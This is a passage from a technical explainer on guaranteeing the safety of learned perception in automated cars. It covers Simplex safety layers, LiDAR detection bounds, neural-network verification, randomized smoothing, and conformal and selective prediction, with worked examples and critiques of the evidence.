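
The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. For example, if k is 0.005 and b is 0.2 metres, the program must find an obstacle 0.5 metres high up to 60 metres away, but one 0.3 metres high only up to 20 metres away. The calculated minimum height stays below 0.5 metres throughout the real sensor's 75-metre range.

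The condition holds only under several constraints. Every beam that hits something solid within range must return a strong enough signal, which fog, smoke, rain, or a very reflective, absorbent or transparent surface can prevent. The obstacle must be too wide to fit between neighbouring beams as they rotate, which means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres. At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle, so the nearest 7 metres need additional sensors. The analysis also allows for slopes, measurement noise and obstacles with a gap beneath them, although the program cannot detect a surface that rises by less than 10 degrees.

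Bansal and colleagues tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the analysis to apply and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as found and 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected all 163 by hand and judged that none was a real miss. In 153 cases, they judged that the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place. The other 10 were repeated recordings of a single vehicle that the program had found but split into two pieces.

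That is a good result, but it is weaker evidence than 7,565 independent successes, because the same vehicles appear in many successive recordings. The researchers also decided themselves which possible misses to excuse. The proof covers only the separation of obstacles from the road. The program then groups the points and filters out noise, and a mistake in either step could still remove an obstacle.

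### From detection distance to a speed limit

Before a car stops, it travels at full speed during the delay between the laser pulse and the brakes, and then slows down. If its speed is v, the delay is L and the braking deceleration is a, the total distance is

D = vL + v² / (2a)

The speed limit in *Perception Simplex* comes from solving this equation for v:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Suppose the detector is certain to find an obstacle 60 metres away, the car brakes at 6 m/s², and the delay is 0.5 seconds. Then aL is 3 and 2aD is 720, so the limit is √729 − 3 = 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. The car travels 12 metres during the delay and 48 while braking. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the limit drops to 63 km/h.

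The distance must also allow for measurement errors. In the Waymo test, an obstacle counted as found if the program overestimated its distance by no more than 10 centimetres plus 5%, which is 3.1 metres at a distance of 60 metres. Subtracting this margin lowers the limit from 24 to about 23.3 m/s.

Weather can have a much larger effect. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze reduces a LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog reduces it to a hundredth. In haze, the range of 75 metres would shrink to 7.5 metres, and the speed limit would fall to 25 km/h. In dense fog, no beam would reach the road, so there would be no guarantee at any speed. The rule probably overstates the loss of range, because it attributes all the signal loss to the air, although the returning light also weakens as it spreads out. But the car still needs a reliable way to measure the LiDAR's current range, which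 the researchers leave to other work.

### Testing the override with missed obstacles

The researchers tested the system in a driving simulator, with a stationary car in the path of the automated one. They combined eight starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s with ten distances from 10 to 100 metres, and ran each combination ten times for each of three versions of the system, a total of 2,400 runs. In one version, the mission layer drove alone. In another, the car braked from the first moment, to show the best result that braking could achieve. In the third, which tested the override, they deleted the obstacle from the mission layer's list.

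For this setup, the speed limit was 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. A car at that speed stops in only about 21 metres, although the simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 metres. Its 32 beams are on average 1.3 degrees apart, about four times the spacing on the Waymo cars, so the detector is certain to find the back of a car only at close range. A denser sensor would raise the limit.

Below the limit, the version with the deleted obstacle had the same outcomes as the one that braked from the start, so the override avoided every collision that immediate braking could have avoided. Some runs still ended in collisions, since no car travelling at 15 m/s can stop within 10 metres. Above the limit, the override had more collisions than immediate braking. Only three of the eight speeds were below the limit, so 300 runs support the main claim, all with the same kind of obstacle.

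The calculated limit assumes a delay of 0.01 seconds, but in the researchers' own measurements the safety layer took up to 0.048 seconds, not counting the wait for new sensor data. Using 0.048 seconds lowers the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 m/s. Still, a designer who wants a guarantee has to account for the whole delay, including that wait.

*Perception Simplex* reports little about unnecessary braking. In one comparison, the car started slowly with an obstacle in the next lane, and the safety layer caused some additional braking but hardly affected the speed. A later study found a much larger effect.

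### Returning constraints to the network

In *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues try to reduce these stops by letting the two layers exchange information. If the learned layer proposes a dangerous action, the safety layer first sends back the constraint that the action violates, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests a new action. If the new action satisfies the constraint, the car carries it out. Otherwise the safety layer brakes.

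The safety theorem states that the system then always chooses an action that satisfies the constraints. Its proof considers the three possible choices. The original and the revised proposals must both pass the safety layer's check before the car carries them out, and the remaining choice is the safety layer's own safe action. This reasoning depends on three assumptions:

- Every action that passes the check is really safe.
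- The car starts in a state from which a safe action exists, and each safe action leads to another such state.
- The safety layer operates within its stated limits, for example those on the height and width of obstacles.

The proof treats each choice as a single step and doesn't include the time a second proposal takes. If that takes a tenth of a second, a car at 24 m/s travels another 2.4 metres. Adding this time to the delay in the earlier example would lower the speed limit to 23.5 m/s.

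The researchers tested this feedback in nuPlan, a path-planning simulator, with an obstacle in the car's lane that the learned layer had missed. The car got past the obstacle and completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the safety layer's braking zone. The researchers don't report a result for the same planner without feedback, so it isn't clear how much the feedback contributed.

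### When the safety layer may use learned information

Information can also flow from the learned layer to the safety layer. Safety designs usually prohibit this because an error in the network could then disable the component meant to catch it. But a safety layer without lane information may brake for a parked car in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues therefore let a network supply the lane boundaries. The safety layer still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores obstacles farther to the side.

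The researchers use a diagram of how information flows through the car's software to derive a rule for which learned outputs the safety layer may use. The safety layer must not use a result that the learned obstacle detector also depends on, because a fault in a shared step, such as image enhancement, could hide an obstacle from both. They also exclude results that depend on the obstacle detector, because these would create a loop that their proof doesn't cover. The safety layer may use lane detection because lane detection and the obstacle detector don't use each other's output.

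If only the obstacle detector fails, the guarantee remains the same as in Perception Simplex. If lane detection fails too, neither system guarantees safety, but the risks differ. Suppose that wrong lane boundaries alone lead to a dangerous plan in 20% of cases, that a missed obstacle does so in 90% if nothing catches it, and that wrong boundaries mislead the safety layer in 50%. When both detectors fail, the researchers' formulas give the following probabilities of a dangerous plan:

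| System | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 56% |
| Learned layer alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 92% |

Here f₁ is the 20%, f₂ the 90% and f₃ the 50%. Bansal and colleagues argue that this isn't a new kind of failure, since a car with wrong lane boundaries is already in danger and earlier Simplex designs also assume that other parts, such as the brakes, work. The comparison with brakes isn't fully convincing, because in Perception Simplex wrong lane boundaries cannot prevent the safety layer from braking for an obstacle in the car's path. In Synergistic Simplex, they can make that obstacle appear to be in the next lane, and the car then only releases the accelerator.

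How much this matters depends on how often both detectors fail together. The rule only requires that neither detector use the other's output, so both may still fail for the same reason. In the experiments, one network produced both results from the same camera and LiDAR. Glare that hides a dark car may also hide the lane markings, which would be a common-cause failure like those of the paired networks. The guarantee also assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles are stationary, although it extends to vehicles moving away.

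### What the exchange gained

The researchers tested the use of lane information in the CARLA driving simulator, running each system ten times for each obstacle position. They recorded the network's driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the car behaved as if the network had not detected it.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
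|---|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both safety designs prevented every collision, but Perception Simplex also stopped the car in nine of ten runs in which it could have driven past. With lane information, this happened in three. Each run ended as soon as the car stopped, so the figures don't show how long a real car would have stayed there. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from a single scenario in clear daylight without other traffic.

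No experiment used both directions of communication at once. The network in CARLA couldn't accept constraints, so the researchers tested the feedback only in nuPlan.

### Why avoiding a collision doesn't require a class

In none of these systems does the safety layer determine what an obstacle is. Bansal and colleagues argue in both 2022 papers that it doesn't need to. Let O₁ to Oₘ be the areas that the obstacles around a car occupy. A position x is free of collisions if it lies outside O₁, outside O₂ and so on. This is the same as lying outside their union:

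x ∉ O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ Oₘ

The car can stay outside the union without distinguishing which part belongs to a truck and which to a fence. Separating existence from class could therefore also help in a case like the pedestrian's. A system that can't classify something as either a person or a bicycle may discard both answers, but the laser still measures the distance to a solid object.

The researchers acknowledge that object classes remain useful for driving well. If the safety layer treats a child beside the road the same as a post, it must either allow for the post moving or risk underestimating the chance that the child will run into the road. Perception Simplex leaves this problem mostly unsolved because it guarantees a stop only for objects that are stationary or moving away.

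### Which tasks can be restated

A classification task can be restated in this way if the safe response depends on something a sensor can measure rather than on the object's class. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a sign above the road. The car only needs to establish that the sign hangs higher than the car's roof, without recognising it as a sign. Similarly, a machine in a factory can stop whenever anything crosses a light barrier, without determining whether it is a hand. A dropped cloth would then stop the machine too. Such unnecessary stops are acceptable in a factory where stopping is safe and rare, but less so on a motorway.

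Reading a stop sign doesn't fit this pattern. The sign matters because of a rule that people have attached to it, and its size and position don't reveal that rule. A stop sign and a round "no entry" sign can stand on identical posts at the same height. The octagon check uses their difference in shape, but the example LiDAR could hardly measure it. On a sign 0.9 metres wide, the corners of an octagon stand out from the sides by less than 4 centimetres. At 30 metres, neighbouring laser points are about 7 centimetres apart horizontally and more than that vertically.

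Even if the safety layer registers the sign, that won't trigger it to act. The sign stands beside the road, so the car won't hit it, and Bansal and colleagues did not count road signs as obstacles. A car that misses the sign and drives into the junction doesn't violate any limit on distance or speed until another vehicle appears. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda that still uses Simplex as the last barrier before a physical action, states the general requirement that a monitor must have access to the relevant state to detect a violation.

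There is also no fallback that is always safe when the sign is unclear, because a needless stop and a missed sign can both cause a crash.

A designer could instead require the car not to hit anything at the junction, which is the purpose of the stop sign. The safety layer would then have to detect crossing vehicles, which the guarantee for stationary obstacles doesn't cover. Authorities also tend to put stop signs where a building or hedge hides the crossing road. A car approaching on that road at 50 km/h covers 14 metres per second and may still be out of the LiDAR's view when the automated car enters the junction.

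The safety layer could enforce stop signs without image recognition by comparing the car's position with a map of every stop sign and braking if the car approached one too fast. This would protect against the CNN missing a sign, provided the position and the map are correct. But the map wouldn't include a temporary stop sign at roadworks until someone added it, so until then the car would still depend on the CNN to recognise it.

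## Proving how a network responds to small image changes

A car sometimes has to depend on its CNN, for example to recognize a temporary stop sign. In such cases, a robustness certificate can at least guarantee that the CNN will classify one particular photograph the same way if the pixel values change slightly.

### What a certificate states

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, give the usual definition. Let N(x)ᵢ be the raw score that a network N assigns to class i for an image x, and let c be the class with the highest score for the original photograph x₀. The certificate covers every image x whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε:

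‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

For each of these images, class c must still beat every other class:

N(x)꜀ − N(x)ᵢ > 0 for all i ≠ c

The smallest of these differences is the margin. Testing cannot show that the margin stays positive, because there are too many possible images to test. A colour picture of 48 × 48 pixels has 6,912 values, and if each can rise by one grey level, fall by one or stay the same, there are 3^6,912 possible images, a number with about 3,300 digits.

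A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a given property. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, call a verifier sound if it confirms a property only when the property holds, and complete if it confirms the property whenever it holds. An incomplete verifier leaves some robust images without a certificate. An unsound verifier is worse, because it may certify an image even though a small change can alter its predicted class.

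### Following an interval through a filter

A patch of four pixels has grey levels of 100 and 104 in the top row and 100 and 101 in the bottom row. A filter with weights of −1 on the left and 1 on the right of both rows gives s = 4 + 1 = 5, a faint edge. If every pixel can change by up to 2, s falls most when both left pixels rise by 2 and both right pixels fall by 2, which lowers it by 8. The opposite changes raise it by 8, so s lies between −3 and 13. The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so its output lies between 0 and 13.

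These bounds are exact, but the next layer loosens them. Suppose a second filter has the opposite signs, so that it responds to edges running from bright to dark. Its result is −s, which lies between −13 and 3, and ReLU turns that into 0 to 3. The next layer subtracts both outputs from 15 to obtain the margin of "stop" over "yield". Interval arithmetic combines the two largest outputs and concludes that the margin could fall to

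15 − 13 − 3 = −1

No patch can produce this result, because one filter's output is always zero when the other's is positive. The true minimum is 15 − 13 = 2, so the class never changes, but the intervals don't prove it.

Each further layer can add to the gap because the interval calculation treats related numbers as independent. The absolute values of this filter's weights add up to 4, so it also makes an interval four times as wide, and six such layers could make it 4,096 times as wide. In the real network, many of these changes would cancel out.

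### Tighter bounds and exact answers

Linear relaxation reduces the gap by keeping track of how each output depends on the pixels. It encloses ReLU between straight lines. In the example, the upper line for the first filter runs from 0 at s = −3 to 13 at s = 13, so its output is at most 13(s + 3)/16. The output of the second is at most 3(13 − s)/16. Their sum is at most

(10s + 78) / 16

This reaches its maximum of 13 at s = 13, so the margin is at least 2 and the certificate holds. The lines happen to fit exactly here, but in a deep network they usually leave gaps too.

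Branch and bound closes the remaining gaps by picking one ReLU and treating its positive and negative inputs separately, because ReLU is a straight line in each case. If s is at least 0, the two outputs are at most 13 and 0, and the margin is at least 2. If s is negative, the outputs are at most 0 and 3, and the margin is at least 12. Even plain intervals are then enough for the proof. If a case remains unproven, the verifier splits it at another ReLU.

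With K ReLUs there are up to 2^K cases, so an exact answer may take far too long. Ren and colleagues save time by splitting several ReLUs at once, since the bounds almost always improve along the way. This cut the average time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems with small images, although the number of cases can still double with each additional ReLU.

The same methods work for CNNs because a layer of filters is a large set of weighted sums. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) shows how to write such a layer as one mostly zero matrix. For AlexNet's first layer, the matrix would have about 45 billion entries, of which only 0.2% could be nonzero. The method also reduces the number of neurons and accounts for the resulting error, so the computed range still contains every output the original network can produce.

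### Which networks verifiers can handle

An annual competition gives the best overview of the tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on cloud computers of equal cost. A verifier settles a task by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Many of these tasks involve small networks that don't process images, and results vary widely between benchmarks.

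| Task | Parameters | Input values | Time limit | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% |
| Small pictures, network without filters | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s on average | 84% |
| Small pictures in 100 classes, CNN | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80% |

The organisers of the last benchmark left out images that a simple method could certify, so 80% understates what the tool can do on ordinary images. But the AlexNet in the stop-sign experiments has at least 15 times as many parameters and 50 times as many input values. The competition's largest CNN has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 tasks alter only a single pixel, so its inclusion doesn't show that verifiers can certify changes to a whole image on a network that large.

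One benchmark uses three traffic-sign networks trained on GTSRB, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. They store most or all of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. The benchmark's 45 tasks allow every pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. They use only three photographs per network, so even a complete set of proofs would cover at most nine photographs.

Developers can also train a CNN to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a seven-layer CNN that classifies small pictures into ten classes. When trained for changes of up to 2 grey levels out of 255, it classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% as both correct and robust. When it was trained for changes of up to 8 levels, those figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

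A wider version of the CNN was more accurate for changes of 2 levels, at 85.4%, but its certified share was only 60.3%. The lower share doesn't show that the network was less robust, because the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14.3% of the images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network.

Verifiers can contain errors too. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one. It recorded one wrong result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, whose developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false certificates. Two researchers created Vibecheck, which came second without a recorded error, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

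A safety assessor would find it hard to qualify any of these large programs. The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to write out their proofs, which a small separate program could then check. Only that checker would need qualification.

### Which images a proof covers

The verifier can also certify a wrong answer, so the certified shares above count only images that the CNN classified correctly. Almost none of the images that the car's camera will record on the road will lie within ε of a test image. To certify these new images, the car would have to run the verifier on every frame, with a limit of a thirtieth of a second instead of 1,000 seconds. Certificates computed in advance therefore apply only to images within ε of the test images, and applying their success rate to the road requires a statistical argument.

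Even a tiny shift of the sign exceeds such limits on individual pixel values. If the sign moves by one pixel, a point on its edge may change from 50 to 200, and this change of 150 is 75 times a limit of 2 grey levels. Engineers can instead define the permitted changes as, for example, camera movements. One of the competition's benchmarks does this for indoor objects, but its movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, are far smaller than the vibrations of a camera on a car.

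Luo and Liu study a network that locates points on a parked aircraft. Their proof covers every blend of the original photograph and several altered versions. These blends can include larger changes, such as local obstructions, but they are not always realistic. If a branch is on the left of a sign in one version and on the right in another, an equal blend shows two half-transparent branches rather than one solid branch in the middle, so the proof doesn't cover a solid branch there.

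### Certifying a larger network with random noise

Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent class. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives the leading class, and p_B the highest probability of any other class. The leading class then stays the same for every change to the image whose Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is less than

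R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A change of length d can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most d/σ each. The two classes can therefore become equally probable only if d is at least R.

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01. Then

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

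AlexNet's input has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 values. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over all of them alters each by 1.16/√154,587 ≈ 0.003, or about three quarters of a grey level out of 255. The same length spread evenly over a sticker of 20 × 20 pixels alters each value there by fewer than 9 grey levels, so the guarantee doesn't cover a clearly visible sticker. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of length √3 ≈ 1.73, which also exceeds 1.16.

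A larger σ would extend the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but stronger noise also makes the sign harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the typical disturbance is half the range from black to white, so the CNN needs training on noisy images. The guarantee applies only to the majority prediction over noisy copies, not to the CNN's prediction for the clean image.

The certificate is also statistical, because the system can only estimate p_A from a sample. If p_A were below 0.99, the chance of the network classifying 688 noisy copies in a row as "stop" would be less than 0.1%. After 688 such answers, there is therefore 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99 and, since the probabilities add up to 1, that p_B is at most 0.01. Only about three times as many copies (2,062) would reduce the 0.1% to one in a billion. But for a camera that takes 30 images per second, even 688 copies of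 each image mean more than 20,000 classifications per second.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but processors round every result to a limited number of digits. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a simple example, the activation function SoftSign:

f(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

With real numbers, f(x) never falls as x rises. In the common 32-bit format, f(15) is 0.9375, but f(15.00000286) is 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input gives a number above 16, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The processor rounds this denominator up, which makes the quotient too small.

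The order of additions also matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding 2 gives 16,777,218. Two processors that add the same products in different orders can therefore produce different scores. Citing earlier studies, Manino and colleagues warn that such differences are large enough to invalidate many proofs.

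The competition's organisers now run each counterexample through one fixed version of the software and accept it as fully correct only if it breaks the property without any tolerance. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, they don't penalise the verifier. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle whether a borderline counterexample is valid on other hardware.

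Verifying the program code itself would account for rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. It is more practical to calculate the largest possible rounding error and require a certified margin that exceeds it. Networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 can avoid rounding by calculating with whole numbers, but the only traffic-sign network of this kind in the competition classified just 81.5% of German signs correctly. None of these measures protects the proof from soft errors.

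### Verifying the networks inside a satellite's fault detector

A hybrid system adds conventional steps that a proof about the network alone doesn't cover. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, encountered this problem in a system that looks for faults in reaction wheels (the spinning discs that turn a satellite) and doesn't process images.

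A conventional program estimates the wheel's friction from its spin rate and torque, and summarises the jumps in friction in two histograms. Fixed thresholds detect two of the four fault types. For each of the other two, a neural network with only ten hidden neurons classifies a histogram as no fault or one of three urgency levels. The verifier Marabou can give exact answers for networks this small.

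The disturbances, however, affect the original measurements, and the networks receive only the histograms. A complete proof would have to determine every histogram that a disturbed recording could produce, but the researchers knew of no tool that could do this for their data-processing program, so they disturbed each recording ten times and noted the lowest and highest value of every bar. Marabou then checked all histograms between these limits.

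The proof holds for those histograms, but the limits are estimated. Longuet and colleagues state that the limits can exclude possible histograms and include impossible ones. Using 100 disturbed versions instead of ten widened the limits by only about 2%, so large omissions are unlikely, but a rare histogram could still fall outside the limits, where the proof doesn't apply. Because the limits can include impossible histograms, a counterexample is also inconclusive. For one recording with 0.5% noise, Marabou found a histogram that raised the urgency from level 1 to level 2, but perhaps no real measurement would produce it.

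Scaling the measurements by more than 2% often changed the reported urgency, but much less often made the network miss the fault altogether. Strong Poisson noise could make it miss every fault. The researchers reasonably argue that verifying the networks increases confidence in the whole algorithm, but the algorithm applies its first thresholds before the networks run. A disturbance could push a recording over one of these thresholds, and the system would then report a different fault without running either network.

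Longuet and colleagues also looked for simple conditions on a histogram that guarantee the network's answer. For one type of fault, they found conditions for "no fault" and for the lowest and highest urgency, though 11% of the lowest-urgency recordings don't meet them. They found none for the middle level or for the other type of fault. A conventional program could check the conditions and, where they hold, give the same answer without the network.

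The stop-sign classifier has the same gap between the network and the rest of the system. Interval bounds work well for its edge filter. The absolute values of the Sobel filter's weights add up to 8, so changing each pixel by one grey level changes the response by at most 8, compared with 600 for the strong edge in the earlier example. The later steps are harder to bound. The outline may jump from the sign to a branch, and a segment's letter changes when the segment's average crosses a boundary. Even with a certificate for the CNN, a tiny change to the image could stop the shape check from confirming the CNN's result.

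## Bounding the error rate from held-out data

Robustness certificates rarely cover how often the CNN will be wrong on new images. To limit this error rate, developers can measure the CNN's performance on calibration images, which are labelled images that they kept out of training. A conventional component can then use the results to replace the CNN's answer with a set of classes, reject doubtful images, or attach an upper limit on the error rate to each answer.

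### A set of classes instead of a single answer

Conformal prediction outputs a set that contains the correct class with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version. For each calibration image, the developers subtract the softmax value of the correct class from 1. The resulting score is near 0 if the CNN strongly favoured the correct class and near 1 if it almost ruled that class out. The developers sort the n scores from lowest to highest and use as the threshold the score at position

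k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the tolerated share of failures and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image, the component computes a score for every class in the same way and outputs all classes whose score doesn't exceed the threshold.

With 999 calibration images and a coverage of 99%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If this score is 0.93, the set contains every class with a softmax value of at least 7%. For an image with 84% for "stop", 11% for "yield" and 4% for "no entry", the component outputs "stop" and "yield".

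If the new image resembles the calibration images, its score for the correct class is equally likely to take any position among the 1,000 scores. In 990 of these positions, the score doesn't exceed the threshold, so the set contains the correct class with a probability of 99%. This guarantee holds however good the CNN is, but a poor network makes the sets larger. If its scores were random noise, a set with 99% coverage would have to contain almost all 43 classes. The score can be any function of the image and the class, and some methods, such as COLEP, also use logical rules about signs to compute it.

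Softmax values alone give no such assurance. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, 2026) reports on two CNNs trained to recognise clothing. The more accurate network tended to be overconfident, but conformal prediction gave valid prediction sets for both.

A target of 99% is low for traffic signs, because the committee that won the GTSRB competition was already correct more often than that with a single answer per image. A target of 99.9% would be more useful, but it requires at least 999 calibration images. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest calibration score, which may come from a mislabelled image. With fewer, k exceeds n, and every prediction set must contain all 43 classes.

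The coverage is also an average over all possible calibration sets, but a carmaker collects only one. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the true coverage for a fixed calibration set. With 999 images and a 99% target, the true share of failures lies between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), a paper on robot navigation, therefore uses a guarantee that holds for one fixed calibration set. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes guaranteeing a minimum coverage with a stated confidence. For 99.9% confidence that the coverage is at least 99%, the threshold has to move from the 990th to the 998th smallest score, which makes the prediction sets larger.

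### Good average coverage, poor coverage of stop signs

Suppose that 1% of all images show stop signs. The prediction sets could omit "stop" for all of them and still reach 99% coverage if they contained the correct class for every other image. Real networks show a milder form of this problem. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, applied conformal prediction with a coverage target of 90% to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Coverage averaged 89.8%, but was 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos.

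Developers can avoid this by calculating a separate threshold for each class. For "stop", they use only calibration images of stop signs, and the component adds "stop" to a set if the score for "stop" doesn't exceed that threshold. With a target of 99%, "stop" should then be absent from the sets of at most 1% of stop signs. This limits how many stop signs the component misses, but the component may still add "stop" to the sets of many other signs. For example, a threshold so high that every set contains "stop" would satisfy the guarantee.

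Setting a separate threshold for each class requires more data. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) gives a minimum of 1/α − 1 images per class. With fewer, the component would always include that class. For 99% coverage, the minimum is 99 images per class, or 4,257 for the 43 classes. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) adds that small numbers of images make the thresholds imprecise. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a class with 10 calibration images and a 90% target has about an 11% chance of true coverage below 80%. GTSRB also has 30 images of each physical sign, so 99 images of stop signs would show only three or four different signs.

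Ding and colleagues propose a compromise that groups classes with similar scores and calculates one threshold per group. The guarantee then applies to each group as a whole, but to an individual class only if all classes in the group have the same score distribution. A designer who needs a guarantee only for stop signs can photograph more stop signs instead of grouping classes.

### Rejecting doubtful images

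With a reject option, the system either outputs one class or gives no answer. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) developed a procedure that keeps the error rate among accepted images below a chosen limit. It accepts an image if the highest softmax value reaches a threshold. The softmax values don't have to be correct probabilities, but the method works best if images with higher values are classified correctly more often.

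To assess a threshold, the procedure counts the accepted calibration images, m, and the errors among them, e. It then finds the error rate b for which

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of m, and the left side is the probability of making at most e errors. If the true error rate were higher than b, so few errors would occur with a probability below δ. The developers can therefore treat b as an upper limit with a confidence of 1 − δ. If there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. For 1,000 accepted images and δ = 0.001, this gives

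b = 1 − 0.001^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.0069

or 0.69%. Three errors among the 1,000 images would raise the limit to about 1.3%.

Developers can't simply test many thresholds this way and keep the best, because one may do well by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv first try a threshold that accepts about half the images. If b is below the target, they next try accepting more images, and otherwise fewer. Each step halves the remaining range. For 5,000 images, this takes 13 steps, so each step may use only a thirteenth of δ. This raises the limit for 1,000 accepted images without an error from 0.69% to 0.94%.

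The researchers tested the procedure with δ = 0.001 and measured the results on images that they had not used to choose the threshold.

| Task | Permitted error rate | Images accepted | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures, 10 classes | 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |
| Small pictures, 10 classes | 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| Small pictures, 10 classes | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| Small pictures, 100 classes | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
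| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |

These networks are old, and more accurate ones would reject fewer images at the same limits. But the number of rejections would still grow quickly when the permitted error rate is far below the network's own. Without rejection, the network for ten classes was wrong on about 65 of 1,000 images. With a limit of 1%, it rejected 214 images, of which it had classified about 58 incorrectly and 156 correctly, and made about 7 errors on the rest.

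Rejecting a stop sign can mean missing it, as with the shape check's veto. The guarantee covers only errors among accepted images, so it would hold even if the system rejected every stop sign. The rejected signs are likely to be faded or partly hidden, and human drivers may miss those too. To limit missed signs, a designer has to use calibration images of stop signs and count each rejection as a miss.

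### Following an image through an uncertainty wrapper

The reject option relies on the CNN's own confidence. An uncertainty wrapper instead uses information from outside the network, such as the weather, to estimate how often the CNN is wrong in similar conditions. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) explains how these wrappers work.

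Suppose a car photographs a sign on a dry day near Cologne, and its operating conditions cover only Germany. The wrapper first performs a scope check, which estimates the probability that the car is outside those conditions, for example by comparing the car's GPS position with the permitted region.

Next, the wrapper measures quality factors, circumstances that can make the image harder to classify. A rain sensor detects no rain, and an image-analysis program detects little blur. A decision tree then sorts the image into a group using a series of yes-or-no questions about these factors, such as whether the blur exceeds a certain value. An algorithm chose the questions from training data so that images in the same group have similar error rates. Once the tree was finished, the developers passed the calibration images through it and counted the CNN's errors in each group.

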